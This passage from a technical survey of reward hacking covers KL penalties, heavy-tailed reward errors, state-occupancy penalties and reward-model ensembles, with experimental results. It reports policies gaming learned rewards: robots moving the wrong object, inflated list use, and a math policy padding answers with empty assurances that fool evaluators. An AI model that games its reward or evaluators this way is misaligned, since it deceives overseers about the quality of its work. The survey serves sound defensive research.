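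| Training iteration | KL divergence per decision (nats) | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |

Wrong-object failures grew at every checkpoint. Stopping at iteration 10 would have produced fewer of them in total, but more for each additional success. Distance from the base policy also did not distinguish good training from bad. With the first drawer policy, Robometer training ended at 2.46 nats and raised wrong-object failures by 10.2 points, but completion training ended at 2.33 nats and raised them by only 1.9.

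### Re-rendering the scene

A wrong-object failure scores high because the camera shows an object moving as if the task were progressing. Luo and colleagues removed this motion from the images. After each simulated attempt, they restored the simulator's state at each of the eight frames, returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and rendered the images again. Robometer then scored the new images with the same instruction. If an attempt had opened only the upper drawer, the new images showed an arm moving in front of an upper drawer that did not move.

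On the drawer base policy's attempts, re-rendering cut the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average score of successes barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the re-rendered reward then increased success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, almost the same result as training on the completion signal. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had amplified decoy stacks, the decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, policies trained on the re-rendered reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer policies, and succeeded about equally often.

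Two controls help explain the improvement. When the researchers re-rendered the images without moving anything back, wrong-object failures increased as before, so the new images alone did not cause the improvement. They also tried withholding the reward whenever an unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm. On the drawer task, this removed the reward for 85 of the base policy's 88 successes, because the robot usually nudged another drawer while opening the right one. Training with this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

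The re-rendered reward needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator because nobody can rephotograph a moment from a real attempt with one drawer closed. The physical robot benefited only because its policies had trained in simulation. Someone must also specify which objects the instruction names. The other objects return to their starting positions before scoring, so the reward can't penalize damage to them. A robot that knocks over a vase while opening the correct drawer would score about as well as one that leaves the vase standing.

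## What a KL penalty limits and what it misses

Developers commonly add a KL penalty to limit the damage from errors in the learned reward. The penalty, β · KL(π‖π₀), depends only on the probabilities that the trained policy and the base policy give to each output, not on the learned reward or the true reward. If a spurious feature and a correct answer start out equally common, the penalty is the same for increasing the frequency of either one by the same amount.

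### The cost of a spurious feature

Suppose that 8% of a base policy's responses use bulleted lists, and that the reward model scores lists higher whether or not they help. The cheapest way to raise their share to 50% is to multiply the probability of every response with a list by one factor and that of every other response by another. The divergence is then

0.5 log(0.5/0.08) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.92) = 0.916 − 0.305 ≈ 0.61 nats

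Best-of-4 sampling has a KL divergence from the base policy of at most 0.64 nats. The base policy puts lists in 8% of its responses, so putting one in every response requires log(1/0.08), or about 2.5 nats. Making lists more common never requires more than this, however little they help. Raising a correct solution from 1% of responses to 50% requires 1.6 nats, which is more than raising lists to the same share.

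A small reward gap is enough to make the lists common despite the KL penalty. To reach a share of 50%, their odds must grow 11.5-fold. The exponential tilt multiplies the odds by exp(gap/β), so at β = 0.1 a gap of 0.24 is enough. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters produce a gap of that size when they prefer the response with a list 56% of the time.

The penalty works better against outputs that the base policy almost never produces. Raising an output's probability from one in a billion to 50% requires a KL divergence of 9.7 nats and, at β = 0.1, a reward gap of 2.1. A particular long string of gibberish is usually far less probable than one in a billion, so it would need a far larger gap.

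Staying near the base policy helps only if the reward model was trained on similar behaviour, and developers often train the two on different data. In the drawer task, for example, Robometer was trained on a broad collection of robot videos, while the base policy was trained on demonstrations of the task. Robometer's scores for wrong-object failures were already too high at a KL divergence of zero, and with a second base policy these failures increased at every divergence the researchers checked.

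### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked when a KL penalty can guarantee a good result despite errors in the reward. They write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error, r̂ = r + e. The guarantee depends partly on how common extreme errors are among the base policy's outputs.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally, exp(ax) · P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every a > 0. A distribution is *light-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls at least as fast as some exponential. The normal distribution is light-tailed, while one with P(X > x) = 1/x³ is heavy-tailed.

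If the base policy's learned rewards are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy has an average learned reward as high as we like and a KL divergence as close to zero as we like. To construct it, choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of all outputs that score above t to c/t, keeping their relative probabilities the same. The average reward rises by about c or more, because a share c/t of the outputs now scores above t. The cost is at most about

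(c/t) · log[1 / P(r̂ > t)]

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t increases. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t and the cost levels off. For c = 10, the exact costs in nats are:

| Threshold t | New share of outputs above t | Cost if P(r̂ > t) = 1/t³ | Cost if P(r̂ > t) = exp(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
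| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the heavy-tailed policy scores over a million once in 100,000 outputs and otherwise behaves like the base policy. A second theorem shows that the average of a light-tailed quantity can hardly change when the divergence is close to zero. So if the true reward is light-tailed, the policy's score can be very high while its true reward is no better than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

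The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. With a fixed β, the objective has no maximum in this case, because the sum Z in the exponential tilt is infinite. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence would more likely grow together, which might allow the true reward to grow too. They are more worried about a common variant in which developers keep adjusting β to hold the divergence near a target. A policy can then raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme, and stay within the target by letting its other outputs get worse. This part of their argument is informal.

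Bounding the reward would rule out the problem, but clipping it can create a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system whose rewards are clipped to a fixed range, so it has no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

### Why light tails are not enough

The same paper also proves that the average true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as β falls to zero, provided that the true reward and the error are both light-tailed and are independent of each other among the base policy's outputs, and that the true reward has no upper limit. Independence helps because outputs with large errors are then no worse on average than the others, so promoting them does not lower the true reward. Gans gave the same reason in the case of a spurious feature that is independent of quality.

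Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normal, and so did the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for extreme scores with an optimization method designed to find jailbreaks. The highest-scoring sequence was so improbable for Llama that producing it just 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These tests measured the whole reward, since nobody can observe the error separately, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences. Still, the results suggest that heavy tails are not the main problem in current language reward models.

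This is puzzling because Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall under strong optimization, which could not happen if the errors were light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true reward.

Spurious features produce this kind of dependence. In the robot arm example, the attempts with the largest error were the fastest, and high speed also kept the fingertip away from the target. In the three-outcome example, no output scored above 1.1, so the tails were extremely light. But all of the error was on failures, and strong optimization still reduced successes from 55% to 9%.

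Errors in the learned reward can limit gains in true reward even if they average zero at every level of true reward. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The learned reward is exact except when the true reward is between −1 and 1, where it has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from large errors in that range, so selecting for ever higher scores can't raise the average true reward above 1. If the errors were normally distributed but independent of the true reward, the average could grow indefinitely.

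### A penalty that the policy could exploit

Tien and colleagues tried to keep their robots close to the reward model's training data, which is arguably a better target than a base policy. During reinforcement learning, they estimated the robots' divergence from this data with the same kind of classifier they had used in their earlier measurements, and subtracted the estimate from the learned reward with a weight of 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10. None of these weights fixed the misidentified reward, and the robots performed worse than with no penalty.

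The researchers think this happened because the classifier gave the policy a second learned score to exploit. They had trained the classifier in advance and did not update it, so a policy could move to states that neither of the classifier's training sets covered and where its output meant little.

The KL penalty for language models doesn't have this weakness. Both policies assign a probability to every generated token, so developers can calculate the penalty directly from them instead of relying on a classifier. The robots also learned from scratch, without a competent base policy to stay close to. The experiment is therefore evidence against a penalty based on a frozen classifier, but provides little evidence about the usual KL penalty. It also doesn't show whether an accurate measure of distance from the reward model's data would have worked.

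### Penalizing changes in states instead of actions

For a robot or a traffic system, the usual penalty compares the two policies' action probabilities in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that it should instead compare the policies' *occupancy measures*, which describe how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there.

The difference matters because small changes in action can accumulate. Suppose a robot works for 1,000 steps and has a 0.01% chance at each step of making a mistake it can't undo. On average, it spends 5% of its time in the resulting damaged state. If training raises the chance to 0.1%, it spends 37% of its time there. The divergence between the two action distributions is only 0.0014 nats per step, but the divergence between the two state distributions is about 0.49 nats.

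Laidlaw and colleagues observed this in a simulator of patients with diabetes, where the policy chooses insulin doses and the proxy reward prioritizes the cost of insulin over the patient's health. The optimized policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy in any state, but the patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. They also proved that for essentially any penalty on action probabilities, and any correlation between proxy and true reward below 1, there is an environment in which some policy improves the penalized objective but has a lower true reward than the base policy.

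They combined the occupancy measure with the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes rare outputs much more heavily than KL does. In the heavy-tailed example with a threshold of one million, the policy's KL divergence is 0.0003 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100 million. The chi-squared penalty is still small for common features. Raising bulleted lists from 8% to 50% of responses gives a chi-squared divergence of 2.4, and using them in every response gives 11.5.

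Computing the exact divergence between occupancy measures is impractical in large environments, so Laidlaw and colleagues also estimated it with a classifier, but unlike Tien and colleagues, they kept retraining it as the policy changed. They called the algorithm ORPO and tested it on the traffic task described earlier and four others. In the pandemic task, the policy sets lockdown rules and the proxy leaves out their political cost. In the chatbot task, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one serves as the true reward. In the tomato task, a robot waters plants, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants look watered to it. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

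| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, states and actions | Chi-squared, states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
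| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as for actions | 16.94 | not tested |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In the glucose and pandemic tasks, penalizing actions alone gave essentially no improvement over the base policy, but penalizing both states and actions did improve on it. In the glucose task, almost all of the gain came from adding states to the penalty, and very little came from replacing KL with chi-squared. Chi-squared made a clear difference only in the tomato task. Its lead on the chatbot task was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

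These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength for each method. A developer who had the true reward could train on it instead. Even the chatbot's "true" reward was another reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on it directly because they found that a policy could exploit it too.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved that, for a chatbot that gives a single response, a KL penalty on states equals one on actions, because the state is the text so far and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. The proof assumes that the policy's choices determine the next state. That assumption fails when a language model holds a long conversation or uses tools, because people and websites also influence what happens next.

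### A guarantee that depends on the correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem on the minimum gain in true reward, described earlier, leads to the objective

maximize (average learned reward) − σ̂ · √(1 − ρ²) · √χ²

where σ̂ is the learned reward's standard deviation and ρ is its correlation with the true reward, both under the base policy. The factor √(1 − ρ²) is 0.10 for a correlation of 0.995, 0.44 for 0.9 and 0.87 for 0.5, so a less reliable reward calls for a stronger penalty.

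In the three-outcome example, the correlation between the learned reward and success is 0.73 when spurious failures score 1.1. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective then succeeds 63.5% of the time, up from 20% for the base policy, and produces a spurious failure the other 36.5% of the time, up from 10%. The exponential tilt reached at most about 55% success. The theorem's guarantee covers only the average true reward, so a particular kind of failure can become more common as long as successes increase enough to compensate.

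A low correlation also limits how much improvement the theorem can promise. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the guaranteed gain, in standard deviations of the true reward, is at most

[(1 − √(1 − ρ²)) / ρ] · √χ²

For a correlation of 0.5 and a chi-squared divergence of 4, this is 0.54. For any correlation below 1, some environments also have a policy that improves both rewards but none with a guaranteed gain above zero. In those environments, the objective gives no reason to leave the base policy.

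### Preparing for the worst reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same assumption but use it differently. They consider every possible true reward that has correlation ρ with the learned reward under the base policy, and look for the policy that does best on the worst of them. Let G be the gain in learned reward divided by σ̂. For any policy that visits only what the base policy also visits, the worst possible gain in true reward, in standard deviations, is

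ρG − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − G²)

Any policy that achieves a gain of G must have a chi-squared divergence of at least G², so this formula penalizes only the divergence beyond that minimum. For the policy that succeeds 63.5% of the time in the example above, Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem guarantees a gain of 26 percentage points, while the new formula guarantees 43.5 points, the policy's actual gain.

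Liu and colleagues also found that the original ORPO algorithm gave its classifier too few training updates per round, so the classifier often missed states that the base policy never visits. Training the classifier longer roughly halved the time that the traffic policy spent in such states. In the table, rewards are in standard deviations from the base policy's average, and "worst case" means the least favourable true reward with the assumed correlation.

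| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, new method | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Chatbot | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The new method did better in the worst case on all five tasks, but it was trained to maximize worst-case reward. On the true reward, it did worse than ORPO on three of the five. Part of that shortfall comes from optimizing for the worst possible reward, which is rarely the true one. The comparison also favours ORPO somewhat, because Liu and colleagues chose the assumed correlation without using the true reward. They tried several values for each task and kept the one whose policy had the best worst case. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.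 They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose this value.

The worst-case figures leave out states that the base policy never visits, because nothing limits how bad the true reward could be there. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the classifier found no such states for any policy. Liu and colleagues suspect it may have failed to recognize them.

A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the calculation also shows which features a policy is most vulnerable to. In the pandemic task, the researchers trained this version without the political cost of lockdowns and added that feature only for the evaluation. Political cost had a weight of 0.97 in the worst-case reward, far more than any other feature, and the policy's worst-case result fell from 0.65 to −0.17. This kind of analysis can identify a feature missing from training,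 but only if someone includes that feature in the evaluation.

### Can staying close make things worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, reported that more cautious early training led to more reward hacking later. They first trained three versions of the 14-billion-parameter language model Qwen3 directly on preference data, with β set to 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38, where a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. They then optimized each version against the average score of three smaller reward models, on school mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. The reward models had learned from general chatbot comparisons, so here too their training data differed from the policy's task.

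For each version, they divided the learned reward and the accuracy by their starting values and measured how far the learned reward rose above the accuracy during training. This measure of damage was 31.1 for the smallest β, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the largest.

The evidence for a causal effect is weak. Even if β made no difference, three results would be in increasing order one time in six. The second stage also used a stronger penalty for the versions with a larger β, so the experiment does not isolate early training. The damage measure is also flawed because it counts only the periods when the learned reward was ahead, and most of the time it was behind. For the smallest β, the gap went as low as −3 million, which suggests that dividing by a starting value close to zero distorted the results.

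The proposed mechanism doesn't fit the data well either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a large β makes the model's responses less varied, which leaves later training fewer ways to improve. But the measured entropy, a standard indicator of variety, was nearly the same for all three versions, at 0.81 to 0.82. Their appendix also derives that entropy should rise with β, which contradicts their argument.

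In the study, the version with the largest β gave responses slightly closer to the reward models' training data than the version with the smallest β did, yet it had the highest damage score. At least in this experiment, being closer to the data did not coincide with less measured damage.

### What the penalties buy

The clearest practical benefit of a KL penalty is preventing collapse. In Laidlaw and colleagues' chatbot experiment, optimization without a penalty reduced the true reward by 7.2 points, while optimization with the best KL penalty raised it by 0.4. If the base policy is good, the penalty preserves most of its good behaviour, and outputs that the base policy almost never produces stay rare unless their scores are very high. But a spurious feature that already appears in several percent of outputs can become common while adding less than one nat to the KL divergence.

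No penalty in this section detects when a reward model scores a particular output incorrectly. The KL divergence of a given policy is the same whether the reward model is perfect or badly inaccurate. The methods of Laidlaw and Liu account for the reward's reliability through ρ, which someone has to supply. Estimating ρ requires true rewards for a sample of the base policy's outputs, and in practice these would come from human judges or another model.

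If those judges share the reward model's error, the estimate will be too high. If the judges in the three-outcome example mistook every spurious failure for a success, they would measure a correlation of 0.9985 instead of 0.73, and the factor √(1 − ρ²) would fall from 0.69 to 0.05. With such a weak penalty, the policy that maximizes Laidlaw and colleagues' objective would produce a spurious failure every time.

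## Reward ensembles and the errors their members share

A KL penalty does not depend on whether a particular score is right. Researchers can catch a wrong score by comparing it with the scores that other reward models give the same output. If one model has by chance learned to reward gibberish, the others probably have not, so a policy gains little by producing it. A group of reward models used this way is called a *reward ensemble*. Christiano and colleagues were already averaging several reward networks in 2017. An ensemble does not protect against a *shared error*, which all its members make in the same direction on the same output.

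### Combining the scores

Suppose five reward models score three responses to the same prompt, and only the first response is good. The table shows four common ways to combine the models' scores.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| Bad answer, one model wrong | 10, −1, −1, −1, −1 | 1.2 | −1 | −1 | −3.2 |
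| Bad answer, all models wrong | 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.44 |

The mean ranks the second response above the good one because one huge error outweighs four sensible scores. The median avoids this mistake as long as most members are right, and the minimum avoids it as long as one member is. Subtracting the standard deviation lowers the score of any response on which the members disagree. But every rule ranks the third response first, because all the members give it similar scores that are too high.

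Cautious rules also reject some good answers. If one model mistakenly scored the good answer −2, that answer's minimum score would fall below the second response's minimum, although its median would still be 1.0.

The scores also have to be comparable. Preference data leave an additive constant undetermined for each prompt, and each reward model may learn a different one. If one model's scores for a prompt are all 10 points lower than the other models' scores, the minimum is always that model's score, and the other members have no influence. The constants don't affect how the mean ranks responses to the same prompt, because they shift every response's mean by the same amount.

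Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with the constants during training. They added a small penalty to the loss for each pair:

0.01 · [r̂(preferred) + r̂(rejected)]²

A pair scored 11 and 9 has a sum of 20. Lowering both scores by 10 keeps the difference of 2 but brings the sum, and therefore the penalty, to zero, so all the models learn to centre their scores on the same value.

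A model whose scores vary ten times as much as the others' also dominates the ensemble's mean. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, therefore shift and rescale each model's scores using held-out data. They warn that one shift per model can still leave differences between models that vary by prompt.

### An optimistic result from 2023

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, October 2023) reported the first systematic test of ensembles against overoptimization in language models. The researchers copied Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on the larger model's labels for 46,000 prompts. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters, who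 often agree only 60% to 75% of the time.

Each ensemble had five members, which started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data.

In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final true score over single models by about 30% when the labels were clean and by about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. The true score never declined when the ensemble used its members' minimum score or subtracted a multiple of the variance from their mean, but it did decline when the ensemble used the plain mean and the labels were noisy. Most of the benefit came from the first four members.

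In PPO training, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization on their own and eliminated it when combined with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. With noisy labels, the variance among the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximized their plain mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. The larger increase suggests that the policy was finding outputs that only some members overrated.

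This setup favoured ensembles. The flipped labels were random, so they did not push all the members towards the same feature. The judge was also a reward model, as in Gao and colleagues' study, so if it had scored answers higher for being long, a policy that wrote ever longer ones would have appeared to improve.

### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

Two months later, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google got more mixed results. They trained their reward models on human annotations and varied both the pretrained network and the later training. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The runs differed only in random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text. They then trained each of the five networks as a reward model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward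 models per task and size.

There were three tasks. In TL;DR, the policy summarized Reddit posts. In Helpfulness, it wrote the next reply in a conversation with an assistant. In XSum/NLI, it summarized news articles, and the reward estimated whether the article supported the summary.

The 25 models performed almost equally well on held-out data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on TL;DR, 69.2% on Helpfulness and 91.3% on XSum/NLI, and the standard deviation never exceeded 1.2 points at any size.

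The reward models' scores diverged once the researchers optimized against one of the models. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the average score it gave rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Models with the same pretraining seed gave the chosen summaries 2.63, and models with a different one gave them 2.35. So about a quarter of the apparent gain disappeared when the scoring model had a different pretraining seed, but only about a tenth when it had the same one. The gap grew with the number of summaries to choose from. Given the same 16 summaries, two models with different pretraining seeds chose the same winner 40% of the time, compared with 57% for two models that shared one.

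Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Every 2,000 steps, the researchers sampled five summaries per post from the policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell during training, and it fell most with a weak KL penalty and between reward models with different pretraining seeds.

Ensembles can use this disagreement, so the researchers built two kinds with five members each. The members of a *fine-tuning-seed ensemble* share one pretrained network, while those of a *pretraining-seed ensemble* each have their own. The table gives the percentage of Reddit posts for which a larger T5 reward model scored the best of 64 summaries above one from the base policy.

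| Reward used for selection | 220 million | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| Fine-tuning seeds, mean | 70.0% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| Pretraining seeds, mean | 72.1% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| Pretraining seeds, median | 71.5% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| Pretraining seeds, minimum | 72.7% | 84.1% | 88.3% |
| Pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 84.7% | 89.5% |

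At the largest size, the pretraining-seed ensemble reduced the share of losses from 14.7% to 10.0%, or by about a third. How the members differed mattered more than how their scores were combined, and the cautious rules had a small advantage only for the smallest models. Larger models also did much better. Five 770-million-parameter models (3.85 billion parameters together) did about as well as a single 3-billion-parameter model. On Helpfulness, the gains at the largest size were smaller, with win rates of 77.9% for single models, 80.5% for fine-tuning-seed ensembles and 81.6% for pretraining-seed ensembles.

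Reinforcement learning put more pressure on the reward models than best-of-n did, and ensembles sometimes failed under it. With the smallest reward models on Helpfulness, weakening the KL penalty from β = 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the policy's average score under the larger T5 model. The score fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with single reward models, from 1.50 to 0.04 with the mean over fine-tuning seeds, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with the mean over pretraining seeds. The pretraining-seed ensemble was the most diverse and its score fell far less, but the policy was still optimized past the point where more optimization helped.

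Even this result may be too favourable, because the larger T5 model had learned from the same comparisons as the ensemble members and could have shared some of their errors. The researchers therefore used a different language model, PaLM 2, to compare outputs from the policies trained on the largest reward models. Ensembles still beat single models, but PaLM 2's judgements showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from the base policy.

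### Reward hacks that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for behaviours that had changed dramatically during reinforcement learning. They found five and measured each in policies trained on either the mean of a pretraining-seed ensemble or one of its individual members, all with 770 million parameters.

On Helpfulness, about 8% of the responses in the preference data contained a list, but about 50% of the trained policy's responses did. On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post. Raters had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and optimization greatly exaggerated both. On XSum/NLI, training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed many of the numbers, which avoids errors in the figures but makes the summaries less useful. Ensembles helped little on this task, probably because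 every member rewarded saying less.

The researchers found these behaviours by hand and did not measure how much each one reduced quality. Some of the lists and longer summaries may have been improvements. But the researchers also show a long reply that failed to answer the user and still got a positive score from every ensemble member.

Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so a simple preference for lists in the data doesn't explain the change. The reward models may have given higher scores to something that tends to accompany lists, such as an orderly structure.

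As in the earlier example of bulleted lists, a very small bias would have been enough to raise lists from 8% to 50% of answers. This policy trained with β = 0.05, half the value in that example, so the required reward gap was also half as large, at 0.12. The policy trained on the mean reached about 50% even though only three of the five policies trained on individual members did, so not every member had to favour lists that strongly.

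Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for examples near the boundary between good and bad outputs, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization moves the policy into regions where all the members make the same extrapolation errors. Suppose five reward models add 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 points for every extra 100 characters. Their scores spread further apart as summaries get longer, but the mean minus the standard deviation still rises by 0.086 per 100 characters and the minimum by 0.08. All four combining rules therefore reward length without limit.

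Changing the random seed can't remove an error that comes from the data. In the earlier robot arm example, the learned reward was a weighted sum of two features. Fitting such a reward to a given set of comparisons normally has a single best solution, so five seeds would produce five identical models with the same mistaken weight on speed. Training each model on its own set of 2,500 comparisons would make the errors independent, and averaging the five models would cut the standard error of that weight from 0.05 to about 0.022. One model trained on all 12,500 comparisons would do equally well. Coste and colleagues gave every ensemble member all of their data because models trained on less of it performed worse. If the raters favour a spurious feature, new comparisons from them will contain the same bias.

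### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of ten reward models takes ten times as much compute to run as one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the models' weights, the numbers inside the networks, to make a single network. Averaging separate networks' weights normally produces a network that performs badly, but it works if the models were all trained from the same pretrained model, because later training moves their weights only a short distance. To make the models differ, the researchers varied the order of the data, the learning rate and other training settings, and started some models from different stages of earlier training.

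Their theory explains which errors this removes. Suppose a training run learns to use some feature with probability p. In a simplified model with very many runs, averaging the scores gives that feature a weight proportional to p, while averaging the networks' weights gives it one proportional to p². The square appears because the feature has to be present in both a network's internal representation and its final scoring layer. A feature that one run in five learns therefore has a relative weight of 0.2 in an ordinary ensemble and 0.04 in the averaged network. A feature that every run learns keeps its full weight in both, even if it is spurious.

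The experiments fit the first part of this prediction. When the researchers swapped 25% of the training labels, the averaged network memorized fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble did and was more accurate on summaries from new sources. When they trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, a policy trained on the average of six reward models beat one trained on the best single model in 79.4% of comparisons.

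The same large language model labelled the training data and judged those comparisons, so any bias in its labels counted as good quality. Ramé and colleagues also limited the ordinary ensemble to two members to save compute, so their results don't show how weight averaging compares with a larger ensemble.

Weight averaging delayed overoptimization but didn't prevent it. Even with ten models in the average, the policy's score from a separate, larger reward model rose and eventually fell. Going from six models to ten delayed the fall but did not raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every reward model relies on the length of a summary, the average probably will too. Networks with different pretraining also can't be averaged this way, so the method can't be used with pretraining-seed ensembles, the kind that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues.

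Other researchers have reduced the computing resources an ensemble needs by giving all its members one shared network, with separate scoring layers or small additions to the network for each member, as *UMM-RM* (2025) describes. The additions worked better than separate scoring layers alone. In both designs, the members still share the pretrained network and any errors that come from it.

### Models from different developers

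If different pretraining seeds help, models from different companies might help more, since their architecture and pretraining text differ as well. There is good evidence that they add variety. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models to score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about love and relationships. The difference was already present in the pretrained language models, before any preference training, and it persisted when the researchers trained both kinds on identical preference data. The study did not test whether combining the two kinds reduces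 reward hacking.

Afrin and Shihab tested reward ensembles in a small best-of-n experiment on school mathematics problems. They tried every possible subset of five reward models from three model families, using each subset to choose among 32 solutions per problem from a very weak language model. Using all five reward models instead of one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points on average and reduced how much the scores overstated quality. No combining rule was clearly better than the plain mean, which selected a correct solution for 10% of the test problems, although about 37% of them had at least one correct solution among the 32. The experiment can't show whether combining reward models from different families is better than combining ones from the same family. Choosing among 32 samples is also fairly weak optimization pressure.

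The drawer experiments in *CriticHack* also used reward models from two teams, but nobody combined them. Robometer and RoboReward-8B both scored wrong-object failures above the average attempt, so an equal-weight average of the two would have done the same (0.78 against about 0.56). The covariance rule therefore predicts that training on this average would also have made wrong-object failures more common, at least under weak optimization pressure.

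Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, to solve school mathematics problems, using evaluator models from different developers. After each solution, an evaluator answered "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". When the policy acted as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. During much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled up with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

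The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the Qwen model itself, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral-Nemo. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy collapsed late in training, as before. The policy had found empty phrases that most of the evaluators accepted.

The collapse happened even though averaging logarithms gives a dissenting evaluator extra influence. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the combined reward is the same as if all four had given it 31%. The experiment is a limited test of ensembles because the evaluators were general language models with no training on preferences, and one of them was the policy itself. But it is the most direct evidence here on whether using evaluators from different developers solves the problem, and it supports Eisenstein and colleagues' conclusion that ensembles reduce reward hacking without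 eliminating it.

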